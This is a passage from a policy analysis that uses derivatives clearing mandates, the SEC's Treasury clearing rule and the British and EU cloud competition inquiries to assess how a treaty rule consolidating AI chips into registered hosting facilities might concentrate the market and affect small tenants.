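Of the capital rules, banks complained most about the leverage ratio, which requires a bank to have capital worth at least a fixed share of its total exposure, however safe that exposure is. When a client deposits money against possible losses, the bank is safer, but under the rule as it stood in 2018 its measured exposure didn't fall. Of the firms that clear for clients, 89% told the Financial Stability Board that the leverage ratio reduced their ability to do so. These firms wanted a looser rule, so their answers alone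 are weak evidence. Bank of England researchers found that the banks most constrained by the leverage ratio cleared about 5% fewer client trades than their peers and were less willing to take new clients.

In 2019 the Basel Committee changed its international leverage ratio rule so that clients' deposits could reduce the exposure counted in the ratio. Concentration did not fall afterwards. If the leverage ratio had been the main cause of concentration, some smaller banks should have expanded by now.

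Low interest rates are another common explanation. Brokers earn interest on the cash that clients deposit, and US short-term rates were close to zero for most of the period from 2008 to 2022. Before paying clients their share, a broker with $10 billion of client cash would earn $500 million a year at 5% and $10 million at 0.1%. Low rates must have made client clearing less attractive. But the number of US swap clearing brokers was at its lowest, 12, in early 2024, when rates were above 5%. Higher rates did not bring firms back quickly, although they may have helped to attract the small brokers that arrived later.

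The work also favors large dealers. If a client fails, its clearing firm has to sell or hedge the client's contracts within days, which takes a trading desk with contacts across the market. Clearing futures requires less of this trading capacity, and many more firms do it for clients. Some firms also left for their own reasons. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when its client Archegos, an investment firm, collapsed, and it then closed much of the business that served such clients.

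The mandate therefore made thousands of traders depend on a service that few firms wanted to offer. Governments could predict how much clearing the rule would require but could not directly control how many banks would supply it. A chip rule would have the same weakness if the government ordered chip owners to move without ensuring that enough hosts wanted small tenants.

### What happened to small clients

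Clearing has high fixed costs for legal agreements, software and credit checks. Banks recover them partly through minimum fees, so infrequent traders pay the most per trade. A hypothetical minimum fee of $100,000 a year works out to $200 a trade for a fund that makes 500 trades a year and $20,000 a trade for a fund that makes five. Actual fees are confidential, so nobody can tabulate clearing costs by size from public data.

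In the Financial Stability Board's survey, 68% of 44 clients had run into difficulties with access, such as failing to open an account or losing one. Among those with clearing arrangements, 31 reported limits on their activity, most often minimum fees or caps on position size, and 17 of 18 clearing firms said they had imposed limits. The firms' answers suggest that small clients were the most likely to lose their accounts, because their trades did not bring in enough to cover the cost of serving them. The sample is small, and clients with grievances may have been more willing to respond, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole market.

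Large clients account for most of the business. At two large clearing houses, the 50 largest of more than 1,800 clients accounted for more than half of all client deposits. A bank can therefore turn away hundreds of small clients without losing much revenue.

Clients expected to need 6.7 months on average to arrange clearing with a new firm, but the average notice period for ending a contract was under three months. Most clients used only one firm. If the host of 1,000 H100s likewise gave three months' notice and the owner needed 6.7 months to find another host, the chips would be idle for 3.7 months, and the owner would lose about $5 million at the rent assumed earlier.

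*Client Clearing and Market Structure in CDS Markets*, a 2026 article on credit default swaps, found that clients who began to clear traded with more of the existing dealers and depended less on any one of them. This makes sense because a client no longer has to worry whether each dealer will still exist in ten years. The article found no sign that new dealers entered, however, and clients were much more likely to trade with the dealer that cleared for them, so the clearing firms won additional business. Similarly, a hyperscaler that hosted a university's chips would be well placed to sell it cloud services.

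Gadgil, Lumsdaine and Paddrik (2026) add in *Clearing Markets and Client Clearing Services* that clearing for clients improves a dealer's own netting, so a dealer with many clients needs smaller deposits for its own trades than a dealer with few.

### Europe's exemption and fair-terms duty

The European Union responded to these problems in 2019 with EMIR Refit, a regulation that exempted small financial firms from compulsory clearing. A bank or fund qualified if its average positions stayed below a threshold for each type of derivative, initially €1 billion for credit and equity contracts and €3 billion for interest-rate, currency and commodity contracts. A firm that exceeded any threshold had to clear every type covered by the mandate.

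The exemption removed the legal duty to clear, but uncleared trades can be more expensive. When a market moves to clearing houses, most dealers willing to quote a good price move with it. In the Financial Stability Board's survey, smaller firms accepted worse prices in the uncleared market to save the clearing fees. An exempt chip owner could have a similar problem if suppliers, repair firms and insurers came to deal mainly with registered facilities.

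From June 2021, the regulation also required firms that clear for clients to do so on fair, reasonable, non-discriminatory and transparent commercial terms. It did not set prices or oblige a bank to accept a client. A small fund could object to an unfair contract, but the duty gave it little help if no bank offered it a contract. People proposing similar duties for data-center hosts could easily miss this limitation. EU law already imposes some contract duties on cloud companies.

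No public study seems to isolate the effect of either measure. The exemption must have helped the firms that no longer had to search for a clearing bank. The concentration figures don't suggest that the fair-terms duty attracted more banks into the business, and at the end of 2025 LCH had 63 members that cleared for clients, one fewer than at its peak. But LCH is in London, which has been outside the EU since 2020, and the duty was meant to improve contracts, not to add competitors. Its effect might show up in contract terms, which are private.

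### The US Treasury market: a mandate with new entrants

A second mandate is about to take effect in the United States, in a market where one clearing house had no rivals. In December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that will require most trades in Treasury securities, the US government's debt, to go through clearing houses. The rules also cover repos, short-term loans in which a borrower sells securities and agrees to buy them back later at a higher price.

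The SEC's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Standards for Covered Clearing Agencies*, published in February 2025, gave the industry another year, moving the deadlines to December 31, 2026 for purchases and sales and June 30, 2027 for repos. Mondaq's *The Desk* (2026) reports that Mark Uyeda, the commissioner in charge, said in September that the SEC did not intend to postpone them again. However, on October 30 the SEC (2026) exempted some repos with foreign parties and between affiliated companies.

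The Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) has cleared Treasury securities since 1986 and was the only firm authorized to do so until late 2025. Three firms are now authorized, according to National Law Review's *To IDB or to ECN?*. The SEC approved a new CME clearing house on December 2, 2025, and ICE Clear Credit, part of the exchange company Intercontinental Exchange, opened its service in February 2026. Markets Media's *ICE Clear Credit’s Treasury Clearing Service Goes Live* (2026) calls ICE's service the first alternative venue for clearing Treasuries.

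When CME won approval for its service, it expected to open it in the second quarter of 2026 (CME Group, 2025), but it later set the date at December 7, just 24 days before the first deadline (CME Group, 2026). The SEC approved one of the service's main attractions, smaller deposits for traders who also hold CME futures, only on November 27, according to Trading Center's *CME, via libera SEC al cross-margining sui Treasury* (2026).

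So a mandate can draw in licensed competitors, even against a firm that had the market to itself for decades. But CME and ICE already ran clearing houses and had the software, staff, members and experience with regulators. At the end of 2023, CME held just over half of the deposits at US clearing houses, and ICE Clear Credit ranked third. A chip rule might likewise attract colocation companies and large specialist clouds more than start-ups.

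The new rivals also have little business left to win. According to Finance Magnates' *CME to Launch Treasury Clearing Weeks Before SEC Mandate Takes Effect*, FICC was already clearing more than $1.2 trillion of Treasury trades a day, with an estimated $300 billion to $400 billion still to move to central clearing. If CME and ICE won all of those remaining trades but took none of FICC's, FICC would still have 75 to 80% of the market. Pielichata (2025) reported in *CME faces battle for clients after Treasuries clearing approval* that some banks were not ready to commit to CME's start date and that FICC was improving its services. The threat of competition may have brought customers better terms even if few switch.

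Patel thinks ordinary Treasury trades are less likely than swaps to end up at one firm because they usually settle the next day, so a bank with opposite trades at two clearing houses doesn't have to tie up deposits for long. But repos that run for weeks could produce a price gap like the one between CME and LCH.

Small firms again face the most difficulty. The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of financial firms that advises the Treasury, warned in *Central Clearing Implementation* (2026) that clearing might not be available to all participants in every region by the deadline. Each contract between a client and its clearing firm can take months or even years to negotiate. In nearly all cleared repos, the client must clear through the firm it trades with, so a fund that wants several trading partners needs several contracts. The industry is trying to separate trading from clearing,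 but it has not yet agreed on standard documents and prices.

*Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review* (Corso, 2026) reports that smaller brokers objected to a proposed fund to cover losses from members' bankruptcies, because they would be paying to protect the clearing house from its largest members. Operators of registered chip facilities could have the same dispute over any shared fund for inspections or security failures.

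After the SEC adopted its rule, even experienced firms needed at least two years to open a competing service, far longer than the 120 days in MIRI's draft treaty.

### Does computing favor a single host?

Clearing draws customers toward one firm because each trader benefits when others use the same clearing house, which economists call a network effect. Economies of scale instead lower a large operator's unit costs, without giving customers a reason to care who the other customers are. Computing certainly has economies of scale, including in compliance.

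But chips don't cancel out the way opposite swaps do. If a bank puts its 100 chips in the same building as a hospital's 32, neither needs fewer chips, and both might be worse off if the building ran short of power.

Sharing chips is the closest equivalent to netting. Suppose each of many tenants needs 100 chips half of the time, at random, and none the rest of the time. A tenant alone has to keep 100, but a pool can keep fewer per tenant because the tenants are rarely all busy at once. The table shows how many chips per tenant would cover demand about 98% of the time.

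| Tenants in the pool | Chips needed per tenant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 25 | 70 |
| 100 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 51 |

A pool of 100 tenants already saves each tenant 40 of the 50 chips that sharing could save. Growing to 10,000 tenants saves each only nine more, so several mid-sized hosts could compete with a very large one on this measure. Many real tenants are busiest during the same working hours, so their demand is less independent than these figures assume, and pools of every size save less. Tenants who want exclusive use of their own chips gain nothing from sharing.

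Hosting has weaker network effects than clearing. Companies that exchange large amounts of data like to be in the same building, and programmers tend to learn the tools of the most popular cloud. These effects can keep customers with one provider, but they leave room for more than one, and three hyperscalers have long competed in the cloud market. Clearing houses are therefore a poor model for how concentrated hosting would become.

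The banks that give clients access to clearing are probably a better comparison for data-center hosts. Both have high fixed costs, prefer large customers and often sell them other services. But the banks guarantee their clients' debts, which is one reason so few firms want the job. A host that only rented out secure space would take on much less risk, so more firms could afford to offer it. If the law made hosts liable for forbidden training on their tenants' chips, they would have to assess every tenant as a bank assesses a borrower. Small tenants would be the first to lose their places, because checking them would cost more than they paid in rent.

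## Cloud providers today: what a few firms can do with control over access

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year, although Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all sold cloud computing for more than fifteen years and customers can in principle switch between them. The figure comes from *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the final decision of an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. It doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers also stay. But the inquiry also found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, which strong competition would normally have reduced.

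A large operator becomes a gatekeeper when its customers cannot credibly threaten to leave. This has happened to some extent in the cloud market, even though no law keeps rivals out.

### What keeps customers from leaving

A cloud company sells hundreds of services besides raw computing, such as databases and login systems, and each company builds them differently. A customer who moves may have to rewrite software, retrain staff and reconnect products from other suppliers. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that OVHcloud, a French provider, told the CMA that these technical differences were the most important obstacle to switching.

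A firm that spends $1 million a year on cloud services might need $300,000 of its engineers' time to switch providers. If it plans three years ahead, its provider can charge up to $100,000 a year more than a rival, or 10% of the firm's spending, before switching would save money. A firm that spends $10 million a year and has the same switching cost would leave if the difference exceeded 1%. Switching costs more for larger customers, but as long as that cost grows more slowly than spending, small customers are easier to overcharge.

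Hyperscalers also charge for moving data out of their clouds, though not for moving it in. The CMA found that these egress fees most affect small customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their spending. At an illustrative 5 cents a gigabyte, a laboratory with 500 terabytes of microscope images would pay $25,000 to move them elsewhere.

Discounts can also discourage customers from moving work to a rival. For example, a provider might take 20% off the whole bill if a customer commits to buying $1 million of services a year at list price, so the customer pays $800,000. If the customer moves a fifth of its work to a rival, it loses the discount and still pays $800,000 for the rest, so the rival would have to do its share for free to keep the total the same. Actual agreements are usually less extreme, and the CMA concluded that other providers could profitably compete against them.

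The most worrying practices come from companies that compete with their own customers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a blueprint for US legislation from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes a case from a Federal Trade Commission investigation in which a hyperscaler gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a large AI partner. Microsoft runs its own cloud and also owns Windows Server and other software that many businesses run in the cloud. The CMA found that Amazon and Google could pay Microsoft more for some of these products than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers.

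An owner whose chips are in a registered facility would be in a different position from an ordinary cloud customer. The table compares the two, and the chip owner's terms come from MIRI's draft treaty.

| Obstacle to leaving | Cloud customer today | Owner of relocated chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software | often the largest cost | small, since the owner keeps its own machines |
| Moving data | egress fees, now falling in Britain | depends on the contract with the host |
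| Moving machines | none | transport, idle chips, 14 days' notice and official approval |
| Running its own chips instead | always allowed | allowed only up to 16 H100-equivalents |

Owners that kept their hardware after relocating would therefore avoid much of the lock-in that cloud customers complain about, while those that sold it and rented computing capacity instead would face all of it.

### The British inquiry and what came of it

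The CMA's figures cover Britain and the European Economic Area together. In 2024, Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the market for basic infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking), and Google had 5 to 10%. These shares put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 1,825 or more, just above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. If all three shares were at the top of their ranges, those firms alone could have brought the index to 3,300. The worldwide index for cloud services is much lower, at about 1,360, because the hyperscalers' shares are smaller.

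The CMA found three harms to competition: concentration and barriers to entry, obstacles to switching or using several clouds, and Microsoft's software licensing. Customers in Britain spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, customers were overpaying by about £500 million a year. The calculation is illustrative, because the inquiry could not determine what prices would have been in a more competitive market.

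These findings are less informative about AI chips. The CMA treated ordinary and AI computing as poor substitutes for each other and noted that only a few customers, mainly AI developers, rented AI chips as infrastructure. A developer that rents bare machines to train a model uses few services specific to its provider, so it can probably switch more easily than a bank with a hundred applications in one cloud. A hospital that buys access to models through its existing cloud account is in a position closer to the bank's.

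The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on their conduct. The board instead accepted voluntary steps on cloud services and announced a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on March 31. Both companies agreed to stop charging egress fees to British customers who switch, for at least 180 days from the decision to move, and to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's.

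The CMA said that AWS and Microsoft had made material progress by October, but it still wanted them to make it easier to manage users' logins across clouds and to move software designed to be portable. It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which could let the CMA address the licensing problem. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and calls its products open, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The final decision on the status is due by February 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), and the next update on cloud services is due in the spring.

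Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, told The Stack (*AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*) that the voluntary approach was sensible and pragmatic. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments from technology giants are hard to enforce. The commitments have so far dealt with egress fees, the easiest obstacle to remove. Abolishing a fee only requires changing a price list, but making two companies' services work alike takes years of engineering that neither has much reason to do. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) shows that the regulator was still collecting evidence from developers on those technical problems in November. The test that matters is whether more customers now switch, and the CMA has yet to publish a new switching rate.

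### The European Union's gatekeeper decisions

The European Union has moved toward binding rules under its Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. The European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) announced investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025, although neither service met the law's numerical thresholds.

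In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on November 30 that a final decision was due within weeks. If designated, the companies would have six months to comply with limits on favoring their own products and locking customers in, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*.

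Amazon says that Europe's cloud market is healthy and that the regulations overlap. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google. The CMA found that Google's share in Britain and the European Economic Area grew between 2020 and 2024, but so did Microsoft's, and Google's was still much smaller. The law's tests for size and number of users missed the two largest cloud companies in Europe, which together hold 55% of the market according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. A chip rule with similar tests could miss a host that controls access for a few hundred institutional tenants.

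### Where the Vanderbilt blueprint agrees with the CMA

Ramzanali names five market features that impede competition. The table sets them beside the CMA's findings.

| Feature | Ramzanali's concern | CMA's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | three companies hold two-thirds of the market | harmful, and likely to last |
| Vertical integration | hyperscalers supply, finance and compete with AI developers | large firms are strong in AI, but AI has yet to change competition much |
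| Conglomerate effects | companies tie cloud services to unrelated products | harmful in the case of Microsoft's software |
| Opaque pricing | private discounts and credits hide the real price | not harmful at present |
| High switching costs | customers cannot threaten to leave | harmful |

Ramzanali and the CMA disagree most clearly on pricing. Hyperscalers give start-ups and researchers free credits, and Ramzanali cites the French competition authority's objection that the credits arrive just as customers are making long-term technical choices. The CMA accepted that smaller providers might be unable to match the credits but found no harm yet, though it said this could change if the credits grew in value. The CMA's conclusion deserves more weight for today's market because it rests on an investigation of how the credits and discounts work. But it depends on there being rivals to make a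 better offer, and a consolidation rule that left two or three hosts would remove that condition.

His blueprint would separate cloud companies from businesses that depend on them, require them to treat customers equally, and make data and services portable. It would also designate cloud computing as critical infrastructure, restrict foreign adversaries' ownership of US providers, and make providers check who their customers are.

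Two of Ramzanali's choices about scope would matter under a chip rule. He sets no minimum size, arguing that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that newcomers should meet the same standards. A 1,000-chip cloud would then face the same fixed costs as Amazon. He also exempts companies that run their own machines, arguing that they do not distort the market. A consolidation rule would turn many of those companies into tenants, who would then need the protection.

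### Evidence that large firms have not closed the market

Ramzanali's two-thirds figure comes from Synergy data released in February 2024, which gave Amazon 31% of the market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. By the third quarter of 2026 their shares were 26%, 19% and 16%. The sum of the squares of the three shares fell from 1,658 to 1,293, and companies outside the top three gained five percentage points. Part of that gain went to specialist AI clouds and SpaceX. Shares would not have changed this much in under three years if the market were closed to newcomers.

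The specialists are less independent than their growth suggests. Ramzanali lists Microsoft, Alphabet and OpenAI among CoreWeave's customers, and Nvidia and OpenAI among its investors. Some of the specialists' revenue thus comes from work that the hyperscalers lack the capacity to do themselves, and could take back once they have built enough. But income from these customers also helps specialists build data centers that other tenants could use.

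AI developers have avoided depending on one supplier. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic uses Amazon and Google, which have both invested in the company, and SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. They can do this because each brings billions of dollars in business, unlike a university department.

Frontier developers also use only part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI arm used about 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's 20.2 million. Even if those four outbid everyone else for new chips, the other three-quarters of the existing stock would remain. But much of it runs its owners' search engines, advertising and recommendation systems, so the amount available to rent is far smaller.

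### How a license would change the market

Today a company can start renting out AI chips once it has money, electricity and a supplier, as SpaceX did in 2026. Under a consolidation rule, SpaceX would also have needed an approved site before its first sale. The CMA already counts large sunk investments and economies of scale among the barriers to entry, and a licensing requirement would add a wait for approval.

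The harm done by the queue would depend on the kind of license. If every operator that met a published standard got one, the barrier to entry would be the cost and the wait. Article V of MIRI's draft would let the government choose where chips go, so it could instead approve a fixed number of sites. The approved operators would then face no new competitors, however badly they served their tenants, and would have a reason to lobby against further approvals.

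A consolidation rule would also restrict customers' last resort, which is to bring computing back in house. Ramzanali notes that investors at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have discussed doing this because cloud bills reduce software companies' market value. Under the rule, only companies that could afford a registered building, or that needed no more than 16 H100s, would have that option.

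The same applies to a customer whom a provider refuses. Suppose each host independently turns away 30% of start-ups of a certain type. The chance that every host refuses the same start-up is less than one in 100,000 with ten hosts and about one in 37 with three. In practice hosts would often refuse the same applicants, so the chance would be higher. A refused start-up can buy and run its own chips today, but under the rule it would have nowhere lawful to run more than a few, even though it could still buy them.

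India's public AI program looks like a test of how government approval affects a market, because it subsidizes computing bought from an approved list of suppliers. The British and European inquiries did not cover the program, so they do not show whether smaller Indian firms or the hyperscalers gained from it. A list with many small domestic firms would be only somewhat encouraging, because a supplier left off it can still sell to unsubsidized customers, whereas an operator that failed to register under a chip rule would have to close its site. The subsidy also brings listed firms customers, which a license alone would not. If two or three firms dominated the list despite the subsidy, that would be a stronger reason to worry that a license would concentrate the market.

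### Remedies and their main objections

**Equal treatment.** Ramzanali would forbid cloud companies to discriminate among similar customers in price, quality or access, and would ban volume commitments, credits and egress fees. American law imposed similar duties on railroads in 1887 and on telephone companies in 1934. For chip hosts, the useful part would be the duty to accept any lawful tenant. Europe's fair-terms rule for clearing banks does not include that duty.

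The main objection to a duty of equal treatment is that it does not limit the price. A host with no competitors could charge a hospital and a bank the same excessive rent and still obey the law. A regulator would also have to cap rents, and would then need to know what hosting costs. The duty would also be hard to enforce if hosts must check their customers for security risks. A host could always find a risk in a small customer it would rather not serve, and an official would have trouble disproving it.

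Ramzanali's proposed law would bar companies that rent out infrastructure from owning AI models, applications or software that depends on it. Amazon would have to sell its cloud business, and the new company could share no staff or directors with Amazon. A cloud provider that owned no AI models would have no reason to give rival developers lower priority. He adds that shareholders might gain, since some analysts think the parts would be worth more separately.

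But separation would leave the cloud companies as large as before. An independent Amazon cloud would still have 30 to 40% of European infrastructure and customers who cannot easily move. The rule would also prevent companies that own AI developers from entering the market by renting out their chips, as SpaceX did. SpaceX would have to break itself up or stop renting its chips to others. Meta could keep its chips and models, because Ramzanali exempts companies that compute only for themselves, but it could not start selling spare capacity without giving up its models. With fewer sellers, small tenants might end up worse off.

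**Publicly owned capacity.** A public or nonprofit host gives tenants an alternative, which limits what private hosts can charge even if most tenants never use it. It would not need to match the hyperscalers in size. By the earlier estimate, clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents total about 600,000 H100-equivalents and draw about 600 megawatts. The universities' center at Holyoke uses less than 15 megawatts, so housing these clusters would take at least 40 such buildings. At Holyoke's original price of almost $95 million each, they would cost about $4 billion. Buildings with the cooling that current chips need would cost more. For comparison, the five hyperscalers invested $230 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

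Time is the larger difficulty. Holyoke took two years to build, and a treaty with a 120-day deadline would send tenants to private hosts long before the public buildings opened. Many would have signed long contracts by then. A government that wanted public hosting to hold down prices would have to start building before the rule took effect, or lease halls from private operators and rent them out on public terms. The government would also be landlord and inspector, so tenants might reasonably want a university consortium or another independent body to run the buildings.

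A law could bar any company from hosting more than a set percentage of the chips in registered facilities. With a 20% limit, five equal firms could hold the whole market, giving a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,000. An 18% limit would require at least six hosts and keep the index below 1,800. Inspectors could easily deal with six companies.

A firm that reached its limit would have to turn customers away, and it would probably keep the largest. The small tenants the rule was meant to protect would be the first to need another host, perhaps in a region with only one other. A national limit would not address a shortage of hosts within a region, and a regional limit might be impossible to meet where power is scarce. Limits also penalize companies that grow by offering a better service. Applying the limit only to chips a company hosts for others would leave Google free to run its own TPUs, and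 would target control over tenants rather than size.

Making it easier to switch hosts would cost less than any of these measures and help most of them work. A law could guarantee owners of relocated chips the right to remove their machines at short notice, ban exit charges, and require the old host to keep the machines running until the new one is ready. Britain's experience suggests that large companies will give up exit fees under pressure. But the right to leave would be worth little if other hosts had no free space.
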